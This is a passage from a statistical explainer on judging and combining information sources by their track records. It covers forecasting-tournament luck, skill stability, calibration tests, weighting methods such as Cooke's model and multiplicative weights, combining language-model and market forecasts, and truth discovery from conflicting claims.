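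Bonferroni's correction doesn't account for how common skill is. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 sources are right 90% of the time and the rest are guessing. About 3.5 of the skilled sources and one of the guessers will have perfect records, so a source with a perfect record has a 78% chance of being skilled. If only one of the 1,000 sources is skilled, that chance falls to 26%. A prior learned from all 1,000 sources would take this into account. When more questions are coming, an even simpler check is to choose the sources on one set of questions and judge them on the next, where a lucky guesser should get about five out of ten right.

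The winner of a large probability-forecasting contest may be far from the best forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually won. For example, a contestant who was typically off by 10 points beat one who was typically off by 15 points 78% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate ones varied more, and there were so many of them that a few happened to err toward the actual outcomes.

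The effect mostly disappears if even the best contestants are typically 15 points off, although the winner is still less likely to be one of the very best than you might expect. Aldous also assumes that contestants make independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. His result is therefore a reason to be cautious about trusting winners, but it doesn't estimate how often the wrong person wins.

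A reader can test how fragile a ranking is by resampling the record. *Learning to forecast* (2022) did this for a forecasting challenge by drawing weeks from it at random to make 10,000 alternative histories. The actual winner came first in 48.5% of them, and the runner-up in 31.8%.

### How stable forecasting skill is

Forecasters who score well one year tend to score well the next, which suggests that high scores are not mostly luck. The largest body of evidence for this comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues compared the accuracy of forecasters who were active in successive seasons and found correlations of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71. Someone who was one standard deviation above average in one season should therefore expect to be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in the next. The accuracy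 measure also depends on how many questions a person answered, so part of the correlation may come from people who are consistently active.

The same past accuracy was much less predictive of how well a single forecast turned out, with a correlation of only 0.13, because one outcome is mostly chance. A track record is therefore a good guide to which people to consult, but a poor guide to whether any one of their forecasts will beat the crowd.

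Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *Superforecasting*, which Tetlock co-wrote, gives a similar year-to-year correlation of 0.65, and reports that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, without the expected slide back towards the average. But the organisers had put them into elite teams, which may have made them better. Aldous argues similarly that if tournaments are poor at identifying talent, the superforecasters' training deserves more of the credit for their results.

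*Human judgement forecasting tournaments* found much less stability. Nine public health practitioners in England took part in two tournaments about the COVID-19 pandemic, and their results in the first barely correlated with their results in the second. With nine people, even a correlation of 0.6 could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence against the larger studies. It is less clear whether the larger studies apply outside tournaments. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. These forecasts were numerical answers to precise questions, which few columnists give.

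### Reliability that varies by topic and over time

A single estimate doesn't show differences between subjects, but separate estimates are less precise because each uses fewer claims. Suppose the newspaper has 100 scored claims, twenty on each of five subjects, and a reliability of about 70%. The standard error is about 5 percentage points for its overall hit rate and about 10 for its hit rate on each subject. Measuring every subject as precisely as the whole would take 500 claims, 100 on each.

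Partial pooling shrinks the estimate for each subject towards the source's overall rate. If a newspaper was right about 3 of 8 claims on vaccines and 70% of its claims on everything else, a separate estimate for vaccines would be 0.38 and a fully pooled one close to 0.70. A prior equivalent to 20 claims at 70% accuracy gives a partially pooled estimate of (14 + 3)/(20 + 8) = 0.61. A hierarchical model can estimate how much to shrink, but only from sources with records in several subjects.

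Tournament organisers can deliberately collect the necessary data. *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* suggests giving each forecaster questions on a broad range of topics at first, then steering them towards the topics they do well on. Organisers would still occasionally assign questions outside a forecaster's apparent specialty, in case the early results were misleading.

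A source's reliability can also change, as when a newspaper loses its best correspondent or an AI company replaces a model but keeps its name. One response is to discount old results, for instance by multiplying the counts of earlier hits and misses by 0.95 whenever a new claim resolves. The latest fourteen claims then carry about half the weight. But the record can never count for more than 1/0.05 = 20 claims, however long it gets, so it would never reliably separate the forecaster who says 0.8 from the one who says 0.7. When the date of the change is known, it is better to start a new record and use the old one as a prior, weighted by how much is likely to have carried over.

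### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, as Section 1 showed. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even the base rate. It can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the outcomes, if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. The randomness is necessary because an opponent who controlled the weather and could predict the forecasts could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

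In a simple method from Foster and Hart's 2021 paper, the forecaster gives only round-number chances of rain, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. For each one, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number expected at that probability.

1. If any number has a gap of zero, announce that number.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring numbers where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. There is always such a pair, because a forecast of 0% can't have been followed by too little rain, or a forecast of 100% by too much.
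3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of their gaps.

Suppose a forecaster has announced 40% on ten days, six of them rainy, and 50% on ten days, four of them rainy. The gaps between the actual and predicted numbers of rainy days are 6 − 4 = +2 and 4 − 5 = −1, so it next announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would widen the gap if it announced 40% and narrow it if it announced 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather does. If the percentages it can announce are closely spaced, the gaps stay small compared with the number of days. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster corrects its past record without using any evidence about the coming weather.

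Few calibrated sources are likely to be gaming the test deliberately. But if uninformed forecasters can pass it, passing is weak evidence of knowledge. Failing is more informative, since a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. Uninformed forecasters can also pass stricter tests of the same type, and *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) lists several proofs of this. Measuring calibration with a different score doesn't help. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that a forecaster who is calibrated by the usual measure is also calibrated under every proper scoring rule with bounded penalties.

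The full Brier score is harder to game because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, while another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first scores 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Hart show that a reader can correct poor calibration as the record grows by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the source gave that forecast. In the long run, this removes the miscalibration part of the score even if the source keeps changing.

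A Brier score of 0.25 could come from an ignorant forecaster, or from an expert in a place where the chance of rain really is 50% every day. Comparing the forecaster with a rival who answers the same questions can settle this. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed number of observations. One such test starts with even odds on the two experts and multiplies the odds after each outcome by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If one expert says 90% every day, the other says 50%, and it rains on nine days out of ten, the odds reach about 40 to 1 in favour of the first. Two experts whose forecasts stay very close would be hard to tell apart, but then it would matter little which one the reader followed.

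In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) instead check whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. In the place where it rains every other day, the forecaster who always says 50% passes an ordinary calibration test but fails this one, because it always rains on the days when the rival says 100%. A true expert is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do, and false experts fail in all but a small set of possible worlds. The guarantee concerns the long run, because the test, as *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) restates it, considers only combinations of forecasts that recur forever. Two sources that each use eleven round numbers can produce 121 combinations, so with only twenty shared questions, a reader would learn more by comparing their Brier scores.

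## Weighting and combining sources by their record

When sources disagree about a question, a reader who wants a single forecast has to combine their predictions. The simplest method is to give every source the same weight. Equal weighting ignores the sources' track records, yet more sophisticated methods often fail to beat it.

### Equal weights

Equal weights are hard to beat because weights estimated from a record contain errors of their own. Suppose two forecasters predict economic growth and their errors are independent, with an average squared error of 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second. If the first gets a weight of *w* and the second gets the rest, the expected squared error of the combination is

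*w*² + 1.5(1 − *w*)² = 0.6 + 2.5(*w* − 0.6)²

The best weight is 0.6, which gives an error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so even perfect knowledge of the two forecasters' accuracy would reduce the error by only 4%. A reader who estimates the weight from twenty past questions will typically miss 0.6 by about 0.11, which raises the expected error to about 0.629, slightly worse than ignoring the record and using equal weights. The reader would need about 23 questions to do as well as equal weights.

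Weighting sources by their record helps more when the sources differ a lot in accuracy. If the second forecaster's average squared error were 4, the combined forecast's would be 1.25 with equal weights and about 0.83 with weights estimated from twenty questions.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, found the same pattern in panels of language models. They gave each model more weight in a subject if it had assigned high probabilities to the right answers on a fifth of that subject's questions, then tested the panel on the rest. With three strong models, weighting barely helped on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, raising accuracy from 93.9% with equal weights to 94.0%. With four more models of varying quality, it raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.3%. On a harder version of the exam, it raised the seven-model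 panel's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.8%. But the best single model got 88.0%, so there the weights mostly made up for the harm from including weaker models.

Wild guesses can also distort an equal average. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, but the experts' middle estimates averaged 533. Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that extreme errors are so common in expert estimates that averaging more of them may never settle on a stable number. A median is safer because it doesn't depend on how far out the extreme guesses are.

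### Log-odds weights for independent sources

For yes-or-no claims, Bayes' rule gives the best weights exactly, provided that the sources make independent errors and each is equally reliable whichever answer is true. A source with reliability *p* is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no. Independent evidence multiplies the odds, so its logarithms add up, and each source should get a weight of

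ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The weight is 0 for a source that is right half the time, 0.41 at 60%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. A source that is right only 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.41, because its "yes" is evidence for "no".

Suppose one source with 90% reliability expects a truce to hold, and five with 60% reliability expect it to collapse. In log-odds, the single source has a weight of 2.20 and the five have a combined weight of 2.03, so if half of such truces hold, this one has a 54% chance of holding. A sixth 60% source predicting collapse raises the combined weight to 2.43 and lowers the chance to 44%. If the base rate isn't 50%, the reader adds its log-odds to the sum.

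The formula is sensitive to errors in *p*, especially near 100%. A source that got all ten of its claims right would have infinite weight at its raw hit rate, so the estimates need shrinkage first. The newspaper from earlier sections, with 16 correct predictions out of 20, gets a weight of 1.39 at its raw rate of 0.80 and 0.85 at its shrunken rate of 0.70. If the newspaper had predicted collapse every time, its weight should be zero whatever its hit rate, because it would have printed the same prediction whether or not a collapse was coming.

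Adding log-odds can produce a more confident forecast than any of the sources gave. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, imagines two well-calibrated doctors examining the same patient. One sees only a scan and the other only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Any average gives 0.9, but someone who saw both results should be more confident, by an amount that depends on the base rate. If half of such patients are healthy, the combined probability is 0.99. If 80% are healthy, each doctor's evidence raised the odds from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. Multiplying the starting odds of 4 by that factor twice gives odds of about 20, or a probability of 0.95.

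Satopää proves that almost every kind of average wastes information in this way when forecasters interpret their own evidence correctly. The loss is small if they all rely on nearly the same evidence. If both doctors had read the same scan, 0.9 would be the right answer.

### Correlated errors

Sources that share evidence also share mistakes, which limits how much a crowd can know. If *k* equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, the expected squared error of their average, as a share of one forecaster's, is

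*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more forecasters never raises that above two. In the extreme case of copying, a hundred websites that repeat one report are worth a single source.

In principle, a reader can adjust the weights for these correlations. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, explain that this often fails because the record is usually too short to estimate so many quantities. Ten forecasters have ten error variances and 45 correlations between pairs. The usual shortcut is to assume that errors are independent and weight each forecaster by the inverse of its error variance. In 2024, Soule and colleagues proposed estimating a single correlation and applying it to every pair.

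Su and colleagues instead combine the record with the current forecasts. Their method starts with weights *s* based on past performance and then chooses final weights *w* that minimise two penalties together. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

Σ *w*ᵢ²(*μ*ᵢ − *μ̄*)² + *λ* Σ (*w*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)²

Here *μ*ᵢ is a source's current forecast and *μ̄* is the centre of the crowd's forecasts. The first penalty discourages putting weight on outliers. The second is a regularisation term, with strength *λ*, that keeps the weights close to those from the record.

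Suppose three forecasters expect growth of 1.0%, 1.2% and 2.6%, and their records justify weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Weighting by record alone gives a combined forecast of 1.85%. With *λ* set to 1, the third forecaster's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.33 because that forecast is far from the others, and the combined forecast falls to 1.61%.

The method beat its rivals at forecasting Walmart's product sales and US economic indicators, and it worked most consistently when the two penalties had similar influence. Its weakness is that it may penalize an outlier who knows something the others don't. Su and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the weights based on past accuracy to protect an unusual forecaster who has often been right.

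### Contribution weighting

In 2015, Budescu and Chen proposed a way to reward useful disagreement. As Su and colleagues describe it, the method scores each person by how much worse the crowd's past forecasts would have been without them. It drops everyone with a negative score and averages the remaining people's forecasts, weighting them either equally or in proportion to their scores.

For example, suppose two people give an event a 60% chance and a third gives it 90%. The crowd's average is 70%, or 60% without the third person. If the event happens, including the third person improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, a contribution of +0.07. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.36 to 0.49, a contribution of −0.13. The third person helps on average if such events happen more than 65% of the time, even if their 90% forecasts are badly overconfident.

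A person who always agrees with the crowd contributes nothing, however accurate they are. Contribution is therefore a better guide than accuracy for choosing whom to add to an existing panel. But it is a poor guide for choosing a single person to consult, and a person's contribution score depends on who else was in the crowd at the time.

### Cooke's classical model

For some questions, experts have no useful record. For example, people deciding how high to build a sea wall cannot wait to see which expert was right about the ice sheets. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, instead tests experts on other questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Scientists used it throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and it has informed studies of nuclear safety and food-borne disease.

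1. For each test question, such as the one about salmonella, every expert gives three numbers: a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that has a 5% chance of being too low.
2. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each of the four ranges that these numbers create. For a calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
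3. The *statistical accuracy* score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
4. The *information* score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
5. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

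Two hypothetical experts each answer ten questions. For the first, five true answers fall in each of the two middle ranges, and the standard formula gives a statistical accuracy of 0.55. The second is overconfident, with three true answers below the low value, two in each middle range and three above the high value, and scores 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score were twice the first's, the first would get about 150 times as much weight.

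Early tests of the method were too favourable. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but the comparison used the same questions that set the weights, as well as the method's own scoring formula. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, his weights did better in 42.

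That is strong evidence that the weights improve the method's own score on new questions. The improvement came from narrower ranges, since statistical accuracy was lower than with equal weights (0.43 against 0.54). Someone who mainly wants the true value to fall inside the range might therefore prefer equal weights.

The way forecasts are combined seems to affect the size of errors more than the weights do. Cooke and colleagues compared the common practice of averaging experts' middle values with two ways of combining their whole distributions. The typical error from averaging middle values was 1.46 times as large as from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as from combining them with Cooke's weights. Cooke's weights therefore cut the error by only about a tenth relative to equal weights, and this comparison appears to include the questions used to set them.

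Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method performs well on new questions and whether it gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. He tested its performance by leaving out one question at a time, setting the weights from the other questions, and predicting the missing answer. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on larger collections and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

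Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance-based weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the combination always gives too little probability to the outcome that was left out.

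The bias is real, but the example also shows a drawback of weighting by record. After any odd number of tosses, one expert must be ahead by at least four to one, although the coin favours neither. The combination would then lean the wrong way on about half of new tosses, and equal weights would do better.

Statistical accuracy doesn't always reward honesty, because it depends on the pattern across all the questions. An expert whose ranges have been too wide could deliberately give one that is too narrow, to bring the share of misses closer to 10%. Colson and Cooke answer that the full score, including the cut-off, rewards honesty in the long run. The Brier score gives a stronger guarantee, because it rewards honesty on every question.

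A typical panel answers only about ten test questions, which may be a more serious problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection from Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The questions are also often related. If a test asks about growth in six countries and an oil shock affects all six, that one surprise may make every expert miss six times. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), Calleo found in simulations that a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts could reject up to 68% when questions were related. He estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions held as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

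Even so, the differences between experts don't seem to be just luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers within each panel, which would make little difference if all its members were equally skilled. Experts' performance varied far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones. The advantage of Cooke's weights was also greatest in panels where the best expert was good enough to get all the weight.

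### Multiplicative weights

When answers keep arriving, a reader can update the weights after each one. The multiplicative weights method does this without assuming anything about how the sources make mistakes.

1. Give each of *N* sources a weight of 1.
2. Forecast the weighted average of their probabilities.
3. When the answer arrives, calculate each source's Brier score for that question.
4. Multiply each source's weight by exp(−*η* × score), where *η* is a learning rate that the reader sets in advance, and go on to the next question.

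In the first section, the newspaper gave the ceasefire a 0% chance of holding, the broadcaster 100% and the newsletter 80%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 60%. If the ceasefire holds, the newspaper scores 1, the broadcaster 0 and the newsletter 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.66, which suits three sources and twenty questions, the newspaper's weight falls to 0.52 and the newsletter's to 0.97, while the broadcaster's stays at 1. The same three forecasts about the next truce would then combine to 71%.

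*Regret* is the method's total score minus the total score of whichever single source turns out to be best. It has an upper limit, which follows from tracking the sum of all the weights. The sum starts at *N* and can never fall below the best source's weight, which is exp(−*η* × *L*\*) if that source's total score is *L*\*. On each question, the sum also shrinks at least to exp(−*η* × *ℓ* + *η*²/8) times its previous size, where *ℓ* is the method's own score on that question. Over *T* questions, these two facts imply that

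regret ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8

The best choice of *η* is √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which gives

regret ≤ √(*T* ln *N* / 2)

With ten sources, this limit is about 0.034 per question after 1,000 resolutions, so the reader can do almost as well as someone who knew from the start which source would be best, even if the sources lie or copy each other. But after 20 resolutions the limit is 0.24 per question, which is almost useless because anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%.

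The formula works for any score between 0 and 1 whose penalty for an average of forecasts is never more than the average of their separate penalties. For the Brier score, a fixed learning rate of ½ gives a better limit, a total of 2 ln *N* for any number of questions. With ten sources, that is 0.0046 per question after 1,000 resolutions but 0.23 after 20. These are worst cases, and the method usually does better, but no guarantee of this kind can make a short record informative.

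A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best single source is a modest one, because even the best source may be poor. A good combination can predict better than any of its members, sometimes because it includes one of the weaker sources.

### Improving a strong source with a weaker one

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows when a language model's forecast is worth considering alongside that of a prediction market with a better record. For example, the market might give an interest rate cut a 70% chance while the model gives it 55%.

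Let *g* be the market's forecast, *f* the model's and *y* the outcome. The reader moves from the market's forecast towards the model's by a fraction *λ*:

*h* = *g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*)

Write *d* = *f* − *g* for the disagreement and *e* = *g* − *y* for the market's error. The combined error is then *e* + *λd*, so the expected Brier score is

E[*e*²] + 2*λ*E[*de*] + *λ*²E[*d*²]

The first term is the market's own score. The expression is quadratic in *λ*, and its minimum is at

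*λ*\* = −E[*de*] / E[*d*²]

which improves the market's score by E[*de*]² / E[*d*²]. The model is therefore useful whenever its disagreements are related to the market's errors. If it tends to be lower than the market when the market is too high, *λ*\* is positive. If its disagreements usually point the wrong way, *λ*\* is negative, and the reader should move away from the model's forecast.

For instance, the market's forecast might be 70% for many events, while the model's is 55% for half of them and 85% for the other half. If 65% of the first half and 75% of the second half happen, the model's forecasts differ in the right direction but by too much. The model's score of 0.2175 is then worse than the market's 0.2100. The best *λ* is one third, which turns the forecasts into 65% and 75% and improves the score to 0.2075. For the interest rate cut, the combined forecast would be 65%.

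More generally, the model's score is worse than the market's by E[*d*²](1 − 2*λ*\*). A model with a *λ*\* between 0 and ½ is therefore less accurate than the market but can still improve the market's forecast when the two are combined.

In practice, the reader has to estimate these quantities from resolved questions. Tiwari and colleagues estimate one set of weights from all the questions and another for each external source, such as a particular market. If a source has *n* resolved questions, its own weights make up *n*/(*n* + 50) of the final weights, and the overall weights make up the rest. The source's share is therefore one sixth with 10 questions and 90% with 450. The system then recalibrates the combined forecast using its past results. Until 150 questions have resolved overall, it leaves out the models and returns the external forecast unchanged.

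They tested this on 4,974 questions with four open-weight models from OpenAI and Meta. The models received the question and the date but not the external forecast, and couldn't search for information. The external forecasts came from prediction markets, crowds of forecasters and statistical models. The benchmark was the external forecast after recalibration, so that simple corrections wouldn't count as an improvement from the language models. It scored 0.0757. The best language model scored 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse. The combination scored 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the benchmark (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

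The improvement varied a lot between sources. The table gives the five largest.

| External source | Questions | External Brier score | Combined Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, a real-money market | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold, a play-money market | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| Crowd forecasts from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER, a crowd forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
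| Statistical forecasts of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |

The Polymarket improvement could be due to chance, but the other four are statistically significant. The models also got less weight on questions with more participants. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. This is probably because large crowds had already used most of the information in the models' forecasts, although the study didn't test this directly.

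Showing the models the external forecast made their own forecasts more accurate but less useful to combine with it. Their Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the most that combining them with the external forecast could improve it fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The correlation between the models' forecasts and the external ones had risen from 0.60 to 0.84. When two sources will be combined, it is therefore better to collect both forecasts before either source sees the other's.

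A model's past results also showed when to trust it better than its stated confidence did. Tiwari and colleagues tested how well each predicted the questions on which a model would beat the external forecast. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the models' stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50, and a prediction based on their record scored 0.68.

The main result still needs confirmation. On 1,173 later questions the improvement was similar, at 0.0023, but the interval included zero, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed about twice as many separate events. The models also made their forecasts after the outcomes were known. The researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's knowledge cutoff, but they can't rule out that some answers leaked into training. Stronger models with access to search might add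 more than these four did, or less if they found only information already reflected in the market.

### Written explanations as a basis for weights

All of these methods except equal weights need resolved questions, which a newcomer doesn't have. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to score forecasters' written reasons on sixty patterns, and compared those scores with past accuracy as ways to choose whom to listen to. Past accuracy better predicted how well a person would do over a season, but the score of a forecast's explanation was slightly better at predicting how well that single forecast would do, with a correlation of 0.16 against 0.13.

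The researchers then took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the best ten or twenty by each measure. Choosing people by past accuracy, or by the average quality of their explanations, improved the combined forecast most clearly. Choosing individual forecasts by their explanations did little, especially when they combined the forecasts with a median. A median already gives extreme forecasts little influence, so removing weak ones changes it less. Because the researchers only kept or dropped forecasts, the test doesn't show how much weight a good explanation deserves.

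Human readers were worse judges of explanations than the language model. On 5,190 explanations that both rated, people's ratings correlated with the forecast's accuracy at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the model's scores. People strongly preferred longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

Scoring all 55,463 explanations in the main study cost about $400, so this is a cheap way to set a newcomer's starting weight until enough of their forecasts resolve. But the forecasters in this tournament wrote their explanations years before anyone scored them this way. People who knew that their influence depended on the sixty patterns could learn to use them in their writing without forecasting any better.

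## Inferring reliability from conflicting claims when the answers are unknown

A reader can use truth discovery when hundreds of websites make conflicting claims about people's birthplaces and nobody can check enough birthplaces to score each site.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, find that all the methods they review share a circular principle, that good sources give right answers and right answers come from good sources. Since a reader knows neither the good sources nor the right answers at the start, the usual procedure is to guess and then improve the guess.

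1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and provisionally accept the answer with the highest total.
3. Reset each source's weight according to how often it agrees with the accepted answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The first pass is a majority vote, but later passes can overrule it.

### Seven questions and five sources

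Suppose five sources answer seven yes-or-no questions. A and B are always right, and the other three each make three mistakes.

| Source | Wrong on | Agreement with the majority | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 6/7 | 1.79 |
| B | none | 6/7 | 1.79 |
| C | 1, 2, 7 | 5/7 | 0.92 |
| D | 3, 4, 7 | 5/7 | 0.92 |
| E | 5, 6, 7 | 5/7 | 0.92 |

The majority is right about the first six questions, where only one source at a time is wrong, but it gets question 7 wrong by three votes to two.

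If each source's weight equals its agreement rate, the wrong answer to question 7 still wins, by 2.14 to 1.71. The accepted answers are the same as before, so the weights never change and the error stays. The log-odds weights from the previous section correct it, because A and B together have 3.58 against 2.75 for the other three. In the next round, A and B agree with all seven accepted answers and the others with only four. (As before, a program has to shrink a perfect rate before turning it into a weight.)

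Log-odds weights work here because they rise steeply as agreement approaches 100%, so two sources that rarely disagree with the majority can outweigh three that disagree more often. All the evidence for these weights comes from the first six questions, so if question 7 were the only one, no method could determine which side was right.

### Dawid and Skene's model

Dawid and Skene published a probabilistic version in 1979. It gives each possible answer a probability instead of accepting one. It also replaces a source's single reliability score with a *confusion matrix*, a table showing, for each true answer, how often the source gives each possible answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model for combining labels from at least three language models of varying reliability, and describes how to fit it in two alternating steps.

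For yes-or-no questions, a source's matrix comes down to two numbers: *a*, the probability that it says "yes" when the truth is yes, and *b*, the probability that it says "yes" when the truth is no. Let *π* be the share of questions whose answer is yes. The first step estimates the answers from the current matrices:

odds of yes = *π*/(1 − *π*) × the product of *a*/*b* over sources saying "yes" × the product of (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) over sources saying "no"

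The second step estimates the matrices from those probabilities. A source's new *a* is the total probability of "yes" on the questions where it said "yes", divided by the total on all the questions it answered. Its new *b* uses the probabilities of "no" in the same way, and the new *π* is the average probability of "yes". The program repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

A newspaper that always predicts collapse has equal values of *a* and *b*, so the model gives it no weight.

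A simplified version, with one reliability per source, starts from the agreement rates in the seven-question example. Its first step gives A and B's answer to question 7 a probability of 0.70. The second step estimates reliability at 0.95 for A and B and 0.61 for the others. Using these estimates, the next round raises the probability to 0.99.

Full matrices need a lot of data because each source's matrix has 20 free numbers on a five-point rating scale. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way to combine ratings from language models, shows that the error from estimating such parameters matters most on small sets of items. It also shows that if quality is really a continuous scale, sorting it into classes causes some error that more items cannot remove.

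### TruthFinder and confidence-aware methods

TruthFinder, a 2008 method for reconciling websites, scores an answer by how unlikely it is that all its supporters are wrong. If a site has trustworthiness *T* and sites err independently, that probability is the product of (1 − *T*) over the supporters. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, give the score as its negative logarithm:

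score = −Σ ln(1 − *T*)

A site's trustworthiness is then the average confidence of its claims. The right answer to question 7 wins by only 3.89 to 3.76 when the agreement rates from the seven-question example are used as starting values.

TruthFinder also treats similar answers as support for each other, so a bookseller who lists two of a book's three authors lends some support to one who lists all three. It uses a damping factor to lower the confidence of every answer, because sites that agree may not be independent.

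Confidence-aware methods account for uncertainty that a plain agreement rate leaves out. Some give less weight to claims that a source states hesitantly. Others account for how few claims a source has made. For example, a site that got three out of three right has a higher hit rate than one that got 90 out of 100. But with a uniform prior, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.40 for the first site and above 0.8 for the second, so a method that uses the lower end rates the second site as more reliable. A third group also estimates how hard each question is and gives more credit for getting hard ones right.

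### When agreement reveals reliability

It may seem surprising that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing a single answer. For yes-or-no questions, the algebra is short. Suppose sources err independently and source *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, whichever answer is true. Write *e*ᵢ = 2*p*ᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect source. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if *r*ᵢⱼ is how often they agree,

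2*r*ᵢⱼ − 1 = *e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ

Two sources give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three sources give three equations, and solving them gives

*e*₁² = (2*r*₁₂ − 1)(2*r*₁₃ − 1) / (2*r*₂₃ − 1)

Say the first source agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 66% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 62% of the time. Then *e*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *e*₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The three sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, or else 10%, 20% and 30%.

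Agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these two solutions, because reversing every answer leaves the rates unchanged. The usual fix is to assume that most sources are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to panels of language models, chooses the solution that better matches the majority vote. This method picks the wrong solution if most of the panel is worse than chance.

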